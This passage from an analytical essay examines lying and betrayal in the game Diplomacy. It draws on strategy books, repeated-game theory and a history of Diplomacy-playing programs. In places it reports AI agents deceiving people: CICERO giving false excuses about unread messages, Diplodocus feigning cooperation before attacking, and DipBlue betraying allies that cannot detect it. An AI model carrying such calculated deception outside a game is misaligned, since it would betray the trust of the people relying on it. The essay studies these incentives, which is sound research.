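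Sharp gives conflicting advice. He opens his chapter on negotiation by saying that only a big lie makes the stab possible, but concludes that good players hide their intentions with ambiguous moves, since lies merely irritate people. He says players should make no promises they cannot keep, do what they said they would do, and wait for their neighbours to become careless. Elsewhere he tells readers to be truthful "nearly always", so that the one lie comes as a shock. He also allows any number of lies about the reasons for a move as long as the player is honest about the move itself, a rule that would have permitted CICERO's false excuses about unread messages.

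A player can prepare to attack an ally honestly in several ways. Pulsipher recommends alliances that last until an agreed point, such as a particular year or the defeat of a particular country, so that a player can attack afterwards without breaking an agreement. Calhamer describes two allies who each name the 17 centres they intend to take. The first to complete the list may then invade the other's territory and win. They could also reserve 15 centres each and leave the remaining four open to both. The allies in these arrangements know from the start that they will eventually fight.

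Some supposedly honest techniques are lies. In *Diplomacy World's How to Lie*, Russia asks a player what Germany is planning. The player knows about a German fleet move but replies that the talks with Germany covered only non-aggression. The article calls this sidestepping the issue, but the reply is false. The same article suggests distracting Germany from Belgium by mentioning signs that Italy may move towards Munich, which is honest only if the player has seen such signs.

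A lie becomes useful when the victim is alert to the danger of a stab. Sharp's book includes an endgame in which Russia can win only by stabbing Italy. Italy can see this on the board, so it should quickly come to terms with England. Russia may want to deny that it plans to attack, because silence would confirm Italy's fears. Suppose the stab would have a 30% chance of success if Russia said nothing and a 50% chance if it gave a false assurance. Under the original threshold of 37.5%, the stab is worthwhile only if Russia lies.

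But the lie may also make Italy angrier. Calhamer says that players who expect to lose no matter what usually attack whoever they think has been most treacherous. If the false promise raised Italy's chance of effective retaliation from 60% to 100%, the threshold would rise to 50% and the lie would gain Russia nothing. So a lie is worth telling when the added chance of surprise outweighs the added harm if the betrayal fails. This is most likely on a move that finishes the game.

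Players can also betray each other in no-press games, where they cannot make verbal promises. Dharna and colleagues quote Zijlstra, the CICERO team member, on a game against Diplodocus, a program Meta built for Diplomacy without conversation. Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Early on, the program moved into one of Austria's home centres, which players would often take as an act of war. It then built two fleets, which may have reassured Zijlstra because fleets cannot reach the two of Austria's three home centres that lie inland. It also repeatedly ordered its units to support his in holding their positions. These supports had no tactical purpose, and he took them as an offer to work together. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched what he calls "a crippling attack".

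Diplodocus had told him nothing false, yet the sequence closely resembles the one the strategy writers recommend. It is less clear whether the program planned it. Diplodocus may have issued the supports because human players respond well to them, then attacked because Zijlstra's position had become weak. Zijlstra doesn't say how the game ended, and a single memorable loss cannot show how often the pattern occurred or how well it worked.

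### Being known as harmless

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wrote in *The Conversation* that honesty is surprisingly effective in Diplomacy, "but not if your opponents know you will never betray them". CICERO played anonymously, so its opponents probably could not work this out, but Walsh thought anyone who knew could easily take advantage. He exaggerated CICERO's loyalty, since it did change its plans and attack allies. His argument is still serious for any player with a reputation, but it applies differently to players who never betray and players who never lie.

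A player who never betrays an ally gives that ally a safe border. The ally can send every unit elsewhere, which at first helps them both. But the ally no longer has to offer anything in return for peace, and it can choose when to attack. Calhamer calls such people "alliance players" and says they may let a neighbour grow very strong and then be engulfed by it. Sharp calls a player who lacks the nerve to break an alliance a "stooge", and he advises readers to acquire one early because then "the game's yours".

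A player who never lies but may attack has a different problem, because neighbours can ask what the player will do next turn. If the player usually answers, a refusal warns them to defend. CICERO's silences before an attack would have been much less useful against opponents who understood the filter that caused them. The player could avoid this signal by never discussing future moves, even friendly ones, but would then lose much of the coordination that honesty is supposed to bring.

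Others reply that people prefer allies who keep their promises. Pulsipher's expert has selfish reasons to avoid lying, since a reputation for reliability makes others more willing to cooperate. He thinks it would take "a peculiar view of life" to ally with someone known to have broken every agreement in twenty games. Even Sharp, who dislikes permanent alliances, admits that two players who trust each other completely have a colossal advantage and very often achieve a draw. Under draw-size scoring, a two-way draw is worth 50 points, three and a half times an equal share among all players, so a loyal player could score very well without ever winning a solo.

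That result requires an equally loyal partner. A reputation for unconditional loyalty will attract such partners, but also players like Sharp who are looking for a stooge. Calhamer also suspected that alliance players might eventually run out of partners they were willing to accept. They can reduce the danger of betrayal by choosing agreements that are hard to exploit. For example, Calhamer recommends that neighbours keep out of the spaces between them that contain no supply centres. If one neighbour breaks the agreement, the first move captures nothing and the other has time to respond.

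Pulsipher's expert can also be reliable and still pose a threat, by promising peace only until a stated date and keeping that promise. The ally can rely on peace until then and knows when to bring its units home, but has a reason to stay on good terms because the agreement may not be renewed. A player this open gives up some of the surprise that a stab needs, and will win fewer solos than an equally trusted player who is willing to attack a year early.

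## When the future cost of a lie exceeds its gain

A player who keeps every promise gives up some profitable attacks now in return for more help later. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much help is still to come. Game theorists study this tradeoff with repeated games, in which the same people face the same choice round after round and can respond to what happened before.

### The basic condition

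Suppose England can gain *g* points this round by breaking a promise to France. With probability *q*, France will punish England by refusing support or attacking, and this will cost England *l* points in every later round. After each round there is a probability δ that the relationship lasts for another. The next round therefore happens with probability δ, the one after it with probability δ², and so on. The expected number of later rounds is

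δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ ÷ (1 − δ).

England expects to lose *ql* points in each of them, so keeping the promise pays when

*g* ≤ *ql*δ ÷ (1 − δ).

Suppose betrayal gains England 3 points, punishment takes away 0.5 points a round, and the chance of punishment is 80%. If δ is 0.9, England can expect nine more rounds, and lying loses it 0.8 × 0.5 × 9 = 3.6 points on average, so honesty is better. If δ is 0.8, England can expect only four more rounds and an average loss of 1.6 points, so betrayal is better. The gain and the average loss are equal when δ is about 0.88.

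Much of the strategy writers' advice is about changing one of these quantities. Under Calhamer's rule against stabbing for one unit, players wait for a larger *g*. An attack that cripples the victim lowers *l*. CICERO's excuse that it had not seen a message lowered *q*, because players who believed the excuse saw nothing to punish.

The formula also assumes that France never forgives. If France holds a grudge for only four rounds, England loses about 1.2 points for the lie even with δ at 0.9, well below the 3 it gains. The grudge would have to last about seventeen rounds for the loss to outweigh the gain. Few Diplomacy games last that long, and players who want to win often have good reasons to work with someone who attacked them two years ago.

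During a game, *g* tends to rise as a lie comes closer to winning the game outright, and δ falls as the end approaches. Both changes make betrayal more attractive, so a player can have good reason to be honest in 1902 and to lie in 1907.

### Why a known last round is a problem

CICERO's league games had sixteen rounds of negotiation and a fixed end date. With the same numbers as before, England expects a lie to lose it 0.4 points for each round that remains. If it lies in autumn 1904, eight rounds remain and it loses 3.2 points, slightly more than it gains. If it waits until spring 1905, seven rounds remain and it loses 2.8 points, which is less than it gains. England should apparently be honest for the first four years and lie in the fifth.

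But France can do the same calculation. If France expects England to lie in spring 1905, it will stop relying on England by then. England then has no later cooperation to lose, so it may as well lie in autumn 1904. France can foresee this, so it should stop relying on England before that autumn. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction.

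*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) gives the standard version. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or betray. Both get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they betray each other. If only one betrays, that player gets *a*, which is more than 1, and the other gets *b*, which is less than 0. In the last round, betrayal is better whatever the other player does. In the round before, neither player's choice can affect the last round, so betrayal is better there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both players always betray each other and finish with 0, however many rounds there are.

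In many experiments, people cooperated for at least part of the game, contrary to the theory, and earned more than it predicted. Kreps and colleagues explained this by assuming only that one player was slightly unsure about the other, without assuming that the players were irrational or kind.

### A small doubt restores cooperation

The players are France and England. France thinks there is a small probability ε that England plays tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Otherwise, England is rational and cares only about its own points.

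France has a reason to take a chance on England. It can cooperate until England first betrays it and betray England from then on. At worst, France suffers a single payoff of *b*. If England plays tit-for-tat, France gets 1 in every remaining round. When many rounds are left, even a small chance of that is worth risking a single loss.

A rational England knows this and has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat. If it betrays France after France has cooperated, it reveals that it is rational, because a tit-for-tat player would never do that. Backward induction then applies and England earns nothing more, so the betrayal is worth at most *a*. If England keeps up the imitation, it keeps France's cooperation. Kreps and colleagues prove that a rational England will copy tit-for-tat for certain as long as the number of rounds left is more than

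(2*a* − 4*b* + 2ε) ÷ ε.

This number doesn't depend on the length of the game. With *a* = 1.5, *b* = −0.5 and ε = 0.1, it is 52. In a game of a thousand rounds, England would therefore behave like a tit-for-tat player for at least the first 948, even though France thinks it 90% likely that England is pretending.

Diplomacy is much shorter than that. With sixteen rounds and the same payoffs, the formula guarantees no cooperation unless France's initial doubt is large. If ε is 0.5, the threshold is 12 rounds, and England is certain to imitate tit-for-tat only in the first four. Cooperation may last much longer, since Kreps and colleagues say their limits are loose. In one of their examples, the limit allows for betrayal in any of the last ten rounds, when it should happen only in the last. Even so, the 1982 result supports honesty more strongly in long relationships than in a game with an eight-year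 limit.

Two experienced players can treat each other as trustworthy for years even if neither believes the other is. Suppose France knows that England is a rational player and not a tit-for-tat player, but England isn't sure that France knows. England will keep imitating tit-for-tat in the hope of fooling France, and France will act as if it is fooled because it also earns more that way.

The kind of doubt matters. Kreps and colleagues also consider players who each think the other might enjoy mutual cooperation. The two can then cooperate until the last few rounds, but they can also betray each other throughout, because each cooperates only if it expects the other to. If only one of them has this doubt, cooperation fails completely. Tit-for-tat works better because it combines goodwill with a threat of retaliation. In Diplomacy, players known to retaliate have an advantage over players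 known only to be nice. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) uses a similar small doubt about payoffs to study how players acquire reputations for being "tough" or "benevolent".

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the 1982 theory in a laboratory and found that it seemed to predict behaviour well. Doubt about the length of the game can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible if the number of rounds is almost, but not quite, common knowledge (something everybody knows, knows that the others know, and so on). A Diplomacy game that runs until somebody wins or the survivors agree to a draw has this kind of uncertainty, though a league removes most of it by announcing the final year.

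### How an enemy becomes credible

Every round of the prisoner's dilemma is worth the same, but a promise in Diplomacy may concern a minor support order one year and the winning centre a few years later. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies how someone decides whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. In this theory, a person becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and may at some point benefit from using that credibility to deceive.

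*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes a basic model in which an adviser, who may be a friend or an enemy, repeatedly sends messages to a listener. The listener later learns the truth and updates their opinion of the adviser. The friend always tells the truth. The enemy wants the listener to do badly, but sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation it can exploit by lying later.

A case with two rounds and simple payoffs shows when the investment is worthwhile. In each round, France has to choose between two moves that look equally good, but only one is right. England knows which one and recommends a move to France. France gains the stake if it chooses correctly and loses it otherwise. The stake is 1 in the first round and 5 in the second. A friendly England wants France to succeed, while a hostile England gains whatever France loses, and vice versa.

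In the second round, a hostile England no longer has a reputation to protect, so it lies if France will believe it. But if it lied in the first round, France knows it is hostile and ignores what it says. France then has to guess, and both sides can expect to break even. For a hostile England that France is willing to believe, the two plans work out as follows.

| Plan of a hostile England | Stakes of 1, then 5 | Stakes of 5, then 1 |
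|---|---|---|
| Lie immediately | 1 + 0 = 1 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| Tell the truth, then lie | −1 + 5 = 4 | −5 + 1 = −4 |

England should help France in the first round and betray it in the second when the large stake comes second, but lie immediately when the large stake comes first. In general, waiting is better if the second stake is more than twice the first. The second stake must be that large because, by waiting, England gives up the gain from an early lie and also helps France with honest advice.

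France may be right to listen even if it foresees all this. Suppose France thinks there is a 60% chance that England is friendly. England tells the truth in the first round whether it is friendly or hostile, so France's estimate stays at 60% after that round. Following the second piece of advice then gains France 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 point on average. Adding the certain point from the first round, France expects to gain 2 points by listening. Four times in ten, England will betray France and France will lose 5 points in the second round, but guessing would gain it nothing on average.

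If France thinks the chance of friendship is only 40%, England cannot rely on this plan. If a hostile England always told the truth first, France would learn nothing from true advice and would still think England more likely to be an enemy. It would then ignore the second piece of advice, wasting England's early honesty. If a hostile England always lied first, true advice would prove friendship, so a hostile England could gain a lot by pretending to be a friend. In equilibrium, a hostile England lies in the first round a third of the time. After true advice, France thinks friend and enemy equally likely. It follows the second piece of advice 40% of the time and guesses the rest of the time, which makes lying first and telling the truth first each worth exactly 1 point to a hostile England.

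Honest players make a well-timed lie more profitable for everyone else. If nobody were ever sincere, a record of truthful messages would not earn trust, and an enemy would have no reason to build one. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, conclude from Sobel that an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend, and that partnerships last until someone exploits the trust they have built. This closely matches the career of Steve Doubleday, the friendly adviser in Sharp's book who attacked when nobody could stop him.

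In Diplomacy, unlike in this case, few players are permanent friends or enemies. England may sincerely want France to survive in 1903 because Germany is strong, and want to destroy France in 1906 because Germany is gone. France then has to judge whether England's interests have changed, and England's old messages are poor evidence of that, even if they were honest.

### Starting with small promises

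France might protect itself by deciding how much to risk in each round. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) uses slightly different roles, with an adviser who is known to be sincere and a listener who may secretly want to misuse the information. Either may set the stakes. If the possible conflict is large and the listener starts with a bad enough reputation, the arrangement that is best for both begins with small stakes and increases them over time. The greater the conflict, the smaller the first stakes and the faster they grow. A biased listener has a reason to behave at first because most of the benefits are still to come.

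Atakan and colleagues find that the stakes should rise just quickly enough to make the biased party indifferent between behaving and cheating. The same holds in the two-round case. Suppose France could divide the total stake of 6 between the rounds as it liked, while still thinking England 60% likely to be friendly. It would expect 2 points from stakes of 1 and 5, 2.4 from 3 and 3, and 2.8 from 2 and 4, which is its best split. With stakes of 2 and 4, a hostile England gains equally from lying in either round.

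Diplomacy players can imitate this by asking a new ally for a minor support before they leave a home centre open. But they cannot control the stakes for long, because the positions of the armies determine how much harm a broken promise can do. A single move by Russia may make England's next message the most important of the game.

### When reputation discourages the truth

A concern for reputation can also make a sincere player less honest. Morris describes an unprejudiced social scientist who concludes that a policy against racism is bad. Racists would also oppose the policy, so honest advice would make the scientist look racist and reduce the influence of the scientist's later advice. If future influence matters enough, the scientist recommends the policy instead. The official who receives the advice knows this, so the recommendation carries no information.

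France might learn that Germany is about to attack England, but a France that wanted to start a war between the two would give the same warning. In Morris's model, if a biased adviser would send a message too often, sending it damages the speaker's reputation even when it turns out to be true. France may therefore keep quiet to protect its reputation, leaving England without an honest and useful warning.

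Some players dislike lying more than others, and their neighbours cannot observe how much. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020) calculates the best result that each type of sender can hope for in a long relationship. This result falls between what the sender could get if the listener knew how much the sender disliked lying and what the sender could get in a single conversation after committing in advance to a fixed mixture of truth and lies. Such a mixture contains just enough truth for the listener to keep acting on the messages. If France leaves its border open whenever England's assurances are at least 80% reliable, England could lie in one out of five and still be believed. That is close to the view that the best player is mostly honest. But it depends on France judging England by its average over many messages, and in Diplomacy France may be eliminated after a single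 false assurance.

### What onlookers change

In a two-player game, the victim has to do all the punishing, but in Diplomacy five other players might help. In the earlier example, betrayal gains England 3 points, δ is 0.8 and France's punishment is expected to reduce England's score by only 1.6. Suppose each of the other five would reduce England's score by 0.2 points a round if it believed France and decided to act. Over the four expected rounds, all five together could reduce it by 4 points. Betrayal then stops being profitable if each of them has at least a 35% chance of believing France and acting on it.

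If the stab eliminates France, the first 1.6 points disappear and the others need a 75% chance. Elimination also removes the player with the strongest reason to keep telling people what England did. If the stab wins the game, nobody's opinion of England matters until the next game.

*A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) studies a firm that sells to a long series of customers, each of whom buys only once. The firm announces what quality it will provide, and later customers can see whether it kept its word to earlier ones. A cheated customer has no chance to punish the firm, but the firm can lose all its later customers.

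Their example also shows why a reputation for honesty can be better than a reputation for always doing the same thing. High quality is cheap to produce in some periods and expensive in others. A firm that customers trust to provide high quality earns 1 in a cheap period and loses 1 in an expensive one. If 70% of periods are cheap, a firm that always provides high quality earns 0.4 on average. A firm known only for keeping its word can announce low quality in the expensive periods, lose those sales and break even, which raises its average to 0.7. Similarly, a Diplomacy player known for honesty can refuse to give support that would be ruinous, while a player known for unconditional support has to give it anyway.

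The customers in this example see whether the firm kept each promise, but onlookers in Diplomacy have only the victim's complaint, which is cheap talk. Suppose England attacks France, and Turkey initially thinks there is a 30% chance that England had promised France peace. If victims always complain about broken promises, and half of those who were promised nothing invent a complaint, France's complaint should raise Turkey's estimate to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46%. If everyone who is attacked complains, the estimate should stay at 30%.

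Even if Turkey believes France, it may not want to punish England. Sending fleets west takes time, and Turkey and Italy would each rather leave the job to the other. Turkey may also be glad that England lied, because the betrayal has just broken up a strong partnership. In a game where players compete for a fixed number of points, onlookers have no general interest in other players keeping their promises.

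Other players do have an interest in useful allies. After England's stab, France has armies, a reason to fight England and few friends. Italy can offer France help in return for support against the English fleet, even if Italy doesn't care about honesty. This kind of punishment is more reliable than moral disapproval because Italy profits from it. It is also less targeted at lying, since Italy would make the same offer if England had attacked France openly without promising anything. It therefore discourages weak and badly timed attacks, with or without lies.

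### Why honesty is possible but not guaranteed

The most general results about repeated games, known as folk theorems, apply when a game has no known end and the players care enough about the future. In such games, almost any set of average payoffs can be an equilibrium, provided that the players could produce it and that everyone gets more than they could secure against hostile opponents. Players stick to the arrangement because the others would punish anyone who departed from it.

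Mutual honesty is one of these results. In the prisoner's dilemma with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −0.5, two players can cooperate indefinitely if each threatens to respond to the first betrayal by betraying the other in every later round. A player who cheats gains 0.5 immediately but loses 1 in each later round, so the basic condition holds whenever δ is at least one third.

But the same threat can support a much less fair arrangement. Suppose France always cooperates while England betrays it every second round, so England averages 1.25 points and France 0.25. If France resists, both players betray each other from then on and it gets nothing. When δ is above about 0.77, neither player can gain by departing from this pattern. Constant mutual betrayal is also an equilibrium at any value of δ. Kreps and colleagues note that with infinite repetition, players can sustain any possible pair of average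 payoffs in which both get more than zero.

Adding conversation doesn't rule out the bad results either. Morris explains that cheap-talk games always have an equilibrium in which listeners ignore every message. Speakers who expect to be ignored have no reason to make their messages informative, so listeners have no reason to pay attention.

Fudenberg and colleagues find a similar trap even when some firms are honest. Customers may suspect that any firm promising high quality is dishonest, so honest firms prefer to announce low quality, and nobody buys. No firm breaks a promise, but the honest firms earn nothing from their honesty, and customers never see anything that would change their minds.

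The paper also shows that a sufficiently patient firm does well in every equilibrium if, in each period, there is a small chance that it can only produce high quality and a small chance that it can only produce low quality. An honest firm must then sometimes promise high quality because it has no alternative, so customers can no longer treat the promise as proof of dishonesty. Each time the firm keeps a promise that customers doubted, they think it more likely to be honest, and they can only make this mistake a limited number of times. This guarantee is of little use to an honest Diplomacy player because it requires a long future and a public record of kept promises.

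A single game of Diplomacy isn't strictly a repeated game, because a captured centre changes every later round and an eliminated player never returns. A club that meets every week comes closer. Two clubs could have the same rules and equally able members, yet in one people rely on promises and shun those who break them, while in the other nobody believes promises. An honest newcomer could do well in the first club. In the second, neighbours would ignore the newcomer's promises, so keeping them would earn no extra support.

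## How rule-based Diplomacy programs handled trust and betrayal

Keeping a promise earns a player help later only if the other players remember it and respond. Before deep learning, programmers had to write explicit rules for this in Diplomacy programs, deciding how an attack should change a program's assessment of the attacker and how much the program should stand to gain before breaking a promise.

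### Diplomat

Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and their colleagues at the Hebrew University built a program called Diplomat in the 1980s. *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* (1995) describes its five modules, named Prime Minister, Ministry of Defense, Foreign Office, Headquarters and Intelligence. Diplomat negotiated with people in a formal language of declarations, questions, suggestions and answers.

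*Evaluation of Suggestions during Automated Negotiations* (Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann, 1989) gives an example from spring 1902 in which Turkey proposes to attack Serbia with Russia's help and wants Russia to move a unit from Warsaw to Galicia. If the program Diplomat is playing Russia, it fills in whatever the proposal leaves out and looks for sets of orders that fit it. It then estimates what each country would gain and compares the result with other plans. Diplomat checks vaguer suggestions, such as an alliance against Germany, only quickly, and keeps talking if it finds some chance of profit.

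Once Diplomat and another player had agreed on a detail, the program assumed that it held until the other player contradicted it in words or actions. Kraus and colleagues found that human negotiators assume the same. Diplomat also recorded its agreements and its beliefs about the other players' personalities and relations.

Diplomat's designers could give it personality traits, including loyalty, and change them during a game. It estimated its opponents' loyalty from their moves and messages to predict whether they would keep an agreement. In repeated-game theory, by contrast, loyalty depends on what a player stands to gain and lose.

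Kraus and colleagues give no formula for weighing the gains from breaking an agreement against the losses. Ribeiro, Mariano and Seabra Lopes (2009) also say in *DarkBlade* that Diplomat's creators did not specify how personality affected its decisions.

Diplomat was apparently good at judging other people's promises. In a check of 63 agreements it had made, it had correctly predicted the ally's intention in 92%, or about 58. But Kraus and colleagues don't report how many of these agreements the allies meant to keep. If it was 58, a program that trusted everybody would have done just as well.

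Kraus and colleagues tested Diplomat over 100 seasons and concluded that it played better than an experienced human. That is only about six games of the length used in CICERO's league, so one or two lucky alliances could have made a large difference. They say that Diplomat broke agreements as human players do, but not how often. Its success shows that a program could negotiate well with people, but not whether its loyalty or its betrayals helped more.

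People may treat a player differently if they know it is a program, but many of those who played against Diplomat did not guess which player it was. Danny Loeb, who worked on a later program in Bordeaux, found that human testers had strong prejudices for or against the computer. He writes in *Challenges in Multi-Player Gaming by Computers* that these prejudices affected their choice of allies much more than anything in the game did.

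### An ally's price

Loeb and Michael Hall divided their program, the Bordeaux Diplomat, into a negotiator and a strategic core. The core searched for good moves for every country and had no information about which one the program was playing. The negotiator gave it a list of alliances, the spaces a treaty had demilitarised and the moves a country had promised to make or avoid. The core then looked for the orders that were best for each alliance as a whole. If two allied units were about to attack each other, the core changed their orders so that they supported each other.

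The core assumed that allies would cooperate. The negotiator decided whether to break a treaty, and passed to the core only the treaties that the program had decided to follow. A negotiator could in principle run the search with and without a treaty's restrictions and estimate the immediate gain from breaking it from the difference.

The Bordeaux Diplomat predicted betrayal by other powers using what Ribeiro and colleagues call a friendliness matrix. For each power, the matrix recorded the smallest gain for which that power was likely to stab an ally. If the program is playing Italy and believes Russia would attack for a gain of two centres, a plan that exposes one Italian centre to Russia is acceptable, but one that exposes three is dangerous. Such a matrix could directly encode Calhamer's rule against stabbing for one unit.

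Loeb and his colleagues also designed a language in which programs could make conditional offers. In one example, France offers England peace on the condition that Paris, Brest and Marseilles stay demilitarised. The negotiator was still unfinished when Loeb wrote about it. A test of the strategic core at the 1992 Computer Olympiad ran out of time after 12 movement phases. Early versions of the core were good at surviving but could not complete a win. These tests did not measure how well the friendliness matrix predicted betrayals.

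### Programs that could only offer peace

The Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE) gave programmers a shared server and a formal language in which their programs could negotiate. Its messages were divided into levels, from alliance proposals at level 10 to explanations at level 130. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2009 that few programs used even level 10. A program limited to that level could propose an alliance but could not explain why it had broken one. By comparison, the learning agents in DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy* could agree on joint plans.

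The standard opponent was DumbBot, which did not negotiate. It gave each province a value and moved its units towards the more valuable ones. John Newbury added negotiation to it and called the result BlabBot. *DipBlue*, by Ferreira, Lopes Cardoso and Reis, describes how BlabBot offered peace to everybody at once. If a player accepted, BlabBot lowered the value it placed on that player's provinces, which made them less attractive targets.

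BlabBot treated these agreements as temporary. The players who accepted peace could defeat those who had not, and then BlabBot would turn on its partners one at a time, usually starting with the strongest. It decided when to betray a partner using a table of the threats between itself and each opponent, where a higher value made betrayal more likely. It used the same method to guess when others would betray it.

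Another program, Diplominator, could make simple peace agreements. Its developers tested it only against DumbBot. Ribeiro and colleagues report that Diplominator did slightly worse than DumbBot when it didn't negotiate and slightly better when it did. Since DumbBot could not accept an offer, any benefit from these agreements must have come from deals between copies of Diplominator.

Loeb had already explained why tests against copies are misleading. A program may reasonably trust a player who suggests good moves, but a copy of the program rates moves the same way and will suggest moves the program already rated highly. The copies will then tend to become allies even if nobody programmed them to recognise each other. So Diplominator's small gain shows the advantage of a truce between programs that rate moves alike, in games where no other player can negotiate. The same truce might have failed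 with a partner that had different plans.

Albert, by Jason van Hal, was by far the best DAIDE program when Ferreira and colleagues reviewed the field, and the only one that could use level 30 messages. Researchers mostly used it as a benchmark for playing strength. Ferreira and colleagues report that SillyNegoBot negotiated successfully alongside DumbBot but was too naive when other players betrayed it. They designed their own program, DipBlue, to notice such betrayals and respond.

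### DipBlue's trust ratio

DipBlue starts by offering peace to every player who can negotiate. It then proposes alliances against the strongest power outside its group, and chooses a new target when that power is weak enough. It can also ask an ally for a particular order, such as support for an attack. When an ally makes such a request, DipBlue agrees only if it rates the requested order higher than the one it had planned for the same unit.

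It keeps a number called a trust ratio for each opponent, starting at 1. Attacks and broken agreements lower the number, while kept agreements raise it, as does a nearby player's failure to attack. From this number, DipBlue calculates

friction = 1 ÷ trust.

A trusted player loses more trust for an attack than a distrusted one does, because Ferreira and colleagues wanted a betrayal by an ally to matter more than another attack by someone already hostile. They do not publish the size of each change in trust, so the following example uses their starting value and formula with invented changes.

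Suppose DipBlue is playing Germany. France has kept several agreements, so DipBlue's trust in it has risen from 1 to 2 and friction has fallen from 1 to 0.5. Russia is an enemy, with trust of 0.5 and friction of 2. France and Russia then both attack German centres. Trust in France might fall to 1, doubling friction to 1, while trust in Russia might fall only to 0.45, raising friction to about 2.2. DipBlue still trusts Russia less, but its opinion of France has changed much more.

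These numbers affect DipBlue's orders through components called advisers, which score each possible order. One scores the position on the map much as DumbBot does, another estimates whether a move will succeed, and a third favors orders in which units support one another. The AgreementExecutor adviser values each deal according to DipBlue's trust in the partner. WordKeeper lowers the scores of attacks on trusted players and raises those of attacks on distrusted players.

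In a simplified example, WordKeeper multiplies the value of an attack by the target's friction, and the other advisers have no effect. Based on the map alone, attacking France is worth 10 and attacking England is worth 8. Before France's attack, France's friction is 0.5 and England's is 1, so DipBlue would score attacking France at 10 × 0.5 = 5 and attacking England at 8 × 1 = 8, and would attack England. After France's attack, France's friction is 1, so attacking France scores 10 and DipBlue would attack France instead.

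DipBlue may also betray France without any provocation. If an attack on France were worth 18 on the map, it would score 9 even at the original level of trust, and DipBlue would prefer it to attacking England. DipBlue therefore discounts the value of attacking an ally, but a large enough gain outweighs the discount. CICERO's small bonus for orders that people would expect after a conversation worked similarly. DipBlue's calculation leaves out how France would retaliate and how much French help DipBlue would lose.

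The trust ratio also doesn't distinguish dishonesty from other reasons for distrust. An attack lowers it whether or not the attacker had promised peace. When DipBlue joins a new alliance, it lowers the ratio for all the alliance's enemies, even those that have never lied to it. A low ratio therefore means that DipBlue treats a player as a threat or a target, but not necessarily that the player has lied.

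### What happened when DipBlue betrayed an ally

Ferreira and colleagues ran 70 games for each line-up of programs and compared average finishing positions, where 1 is best and equally good players would average 4. NoPress was a version of DipBlue without negotiation or trust. Slave accepted every request it could carry out. Naive could make agreements and turn down bad ones, but could not detect when another player broke one.

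| Programs facing DumbBots | Result |
|---|---|
| NoPress alone | Average position 4.3 |
| DipBlue alone | Average position 4.63 |
| Naive and Slave | Naive did slightly better than NoPress; Slave did worse |
| DipBlue and Slave | DipBlue did better than NoPress and Naive; Slave also gained |
| DipBlue and Naive | DipBlue's best result; Naive did worse than NoPress |
| Two copies of DipBlue | Better than NoPress, but worse than DipBlue with Naive |

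DipBlue finished slightly lower than NoPress when it had nobody to negotiate with. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that its trust ratio made it too aggressive towards neighbours who attacked it. This is plausible, since programs in their experiments did better when their enemies were further away. But the difference could also be luck. If a program were equally likely to finish anywhere from first to seventh, its average positions in two sets of 70 games would often differ by 0.3 or more.

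The country assigned to a program also added noise to its results. The programs' win rates ranged from 0.36% to 44.5% depending on the country, compared with 7.23% to 15.8% in human tournaments. In 70 games, a program would play each country only about ten times, so unusually good or bad assignments could change its average considerably.

DipBlue did best when its partner was Naive. It could betray Naive without being noticed, and the DumbBots could not receive complaints. The probability of punishment, *q*, in the earlier formula for when to keep a promise was therefore zero, so any immediate gain justified betrayal. Naive finished lower than NoPress did in its own games, which suggests Naive would have done better without negotiating. Ferreira and colleagues take this as evidence that a player who may be betrayed needs a way to judge trust.

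When DipBlue faced another DipBlue, each could detect the other's betrayals, and their average result was worse. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that a traitor suffers from being caught. That is probably part of the explanation, but each program now also had a partner that might betray it, so the average combines the harm from retaliation with the harm from being betrayed. Testing DipBlue with a partner that could detect betrayal but never committed it would have separated the two effects.

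The two copies did better than NoPress had done alone, even though their alliances often broke down. Loeb's objection applies here too, because two copies value moves the same way and can agree easily. Their advantage may also have come from facing five programs that could not make alliances.

DipBlue benefited from having Slave as a partner, but Slave followed its suggestions automatically, so DipBlue did not have to earn trust by keeping its word. This is another reason not to treat a gain from negotiation as a gain from honesty. Ferreira and colleagues also expected nearby allies to be the most useful, because they could support each other's units, but found no advantage from being nearby. If trust had helped mainly by producing well-coordinated support, nearby allies should have done better.

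The experiment did not include a version of DipBlue that keeps every agreement, playing in the same line-ups as the version that breaks them. Running both versions alongside Naive would have shown how much DipBlue gained from betrayal, and running them against a partner able to retaliate would have shown whether honesty was better.

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition held Diplomacy contests in 2017 and 2018, and none of the negotiation algorithms entered significantly improved on a baseline program that did not negotiate. If agreements bring a program no extra centres, it loses nothing when its partners stop trusting it, so these contests could not show whether honesty benefits better negotiators.

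## Whether punishment removes the promise-breaker's advantage

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) measures the value of breaking promises by comparing a program that breaks them with the same program keeping them. The researchers, at DeepMind, gave one strong Diplomacy program several rules for handling agreements and ran thousands of games between the resulting agents.

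The original program could not communicate. It had learned by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). One of its neural networks proposed orders for a position, and another estimated each player's chance of winning. The researchers froze both networks, so all the agents had the same tactical skill and differed only in how they made, kept, broke and enforced agreements.

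### Contracts for one turn

A contract in these games limits the orders that two players may give on the coming turn only. In one example, the first player agrees not to move its unit in Ruhr to Burgundy and to move its unit in Piedmont to Marseilles, and the second agrees to move its unit in Brest to Gascony.

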